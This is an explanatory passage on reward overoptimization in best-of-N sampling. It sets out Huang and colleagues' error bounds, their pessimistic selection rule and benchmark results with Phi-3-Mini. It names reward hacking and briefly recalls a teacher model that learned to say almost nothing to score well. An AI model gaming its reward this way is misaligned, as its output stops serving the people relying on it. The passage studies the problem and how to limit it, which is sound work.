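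Researchers call this reward overoptimization, or reward hacking. The last section's teacher, which learned to say almost nothing, is another example, although in that case the optimization happened during training.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far such errors can mislead the selection. Let e² be the reward model's average squared error on ordinary answers from the language model. Choosing among N answers makes any particular answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the average squared error on the chosen answer is at most N times e². The average overestimate is therefore at most e√N. With e = 0.05, this is 0.16 for ten answers and 0.5 for 100.

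Their pessimistic alternative limits how much more likely any answer can become, however many answers the language model writes. It works in two steps:

1. From a sample of answers, it computes a cutoff h. An answer with predicted reward r gets a weight of (r − h)/c if r is above h, and 0 otherwise. The parameter c sets the degree of pessimism, and h is chosen so that the weights average 1.
2. It goes through the answers one by one and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one it accepts.

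If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no weight can be much larger than 1/c. With c = 0.1, the bad answer that turns up once in 1,000 tries has only about a 1% chance of being returned, even if N is 8,192.

The limit also applies to excellent answers that the language model rarely writes, and this is where caution has its price. Let C measure how rare good answers are. If the standard of comparison is a policy that always answers correctly, and the language model does so a quarter of the time, C is 4. Leaving out constants, the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most

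e√C + c · C + e²/c.

The second term is the loss from caution, and the third is the loss from trusting the reward model. With e = 0.05 and C = 4, the best c is 0.025, which makes each of the three terms 0.1. Raising c to 0.1 increases the second term to 0.4 and reduces the third to 0.025. Lowering c to 0.005 reduces the second to 0.02 and increases the third to 0.5. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order of e√C in the worst case, so the rule with the right c is optimal up to a constant factor. Best-of-N can't always achieve this, even with the best N.

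The experiments used four reward models with between 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much, in per cent, each rule improved the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from 2024. The first number in each cell is for the pessimistic rule and the second for best-of-N with 8,192 answers. The reward models are in order of size.

| Test | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
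|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| MMLU (mathematics and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 21.1 / 16.2 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 3.4 / 3.3 | 18.4 / 15.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N made the answers worse on two of the three tests. Some wrong answers happened to get very high scores, and with thousands of answers to choose from, it often picked one. On school mathematics, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. The pessimistic rule avoided most of this damage.

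The pessimistic rule had the higher average in eight of the 12 comparisons, by up to 6.7 points, and was behind by less than 1 point in the other four. Many of these differences are not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because the tests count answers only as right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-N with a suitable N is nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference when answer quality varies more, as with the correctness of a whole proof.

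The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule somewhat, since it used the best c for each case, while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 answers. A developer could have avoided some of the damage by choosing a smaller N. The pessimistic rule needs more answers than best-of-N to reach its theoretical guarantee, on the order of 1/e instead of 1/e^(2/3). For e = 0.01 that is about 100 instead of 22, ignoring constants and the effect of C. The best c depends on e and C, which a developer usually doesn't know, so they still have to tune c. But once c is fixed, generating more answers does little harm, whereas it can make best-of-N's result worse.
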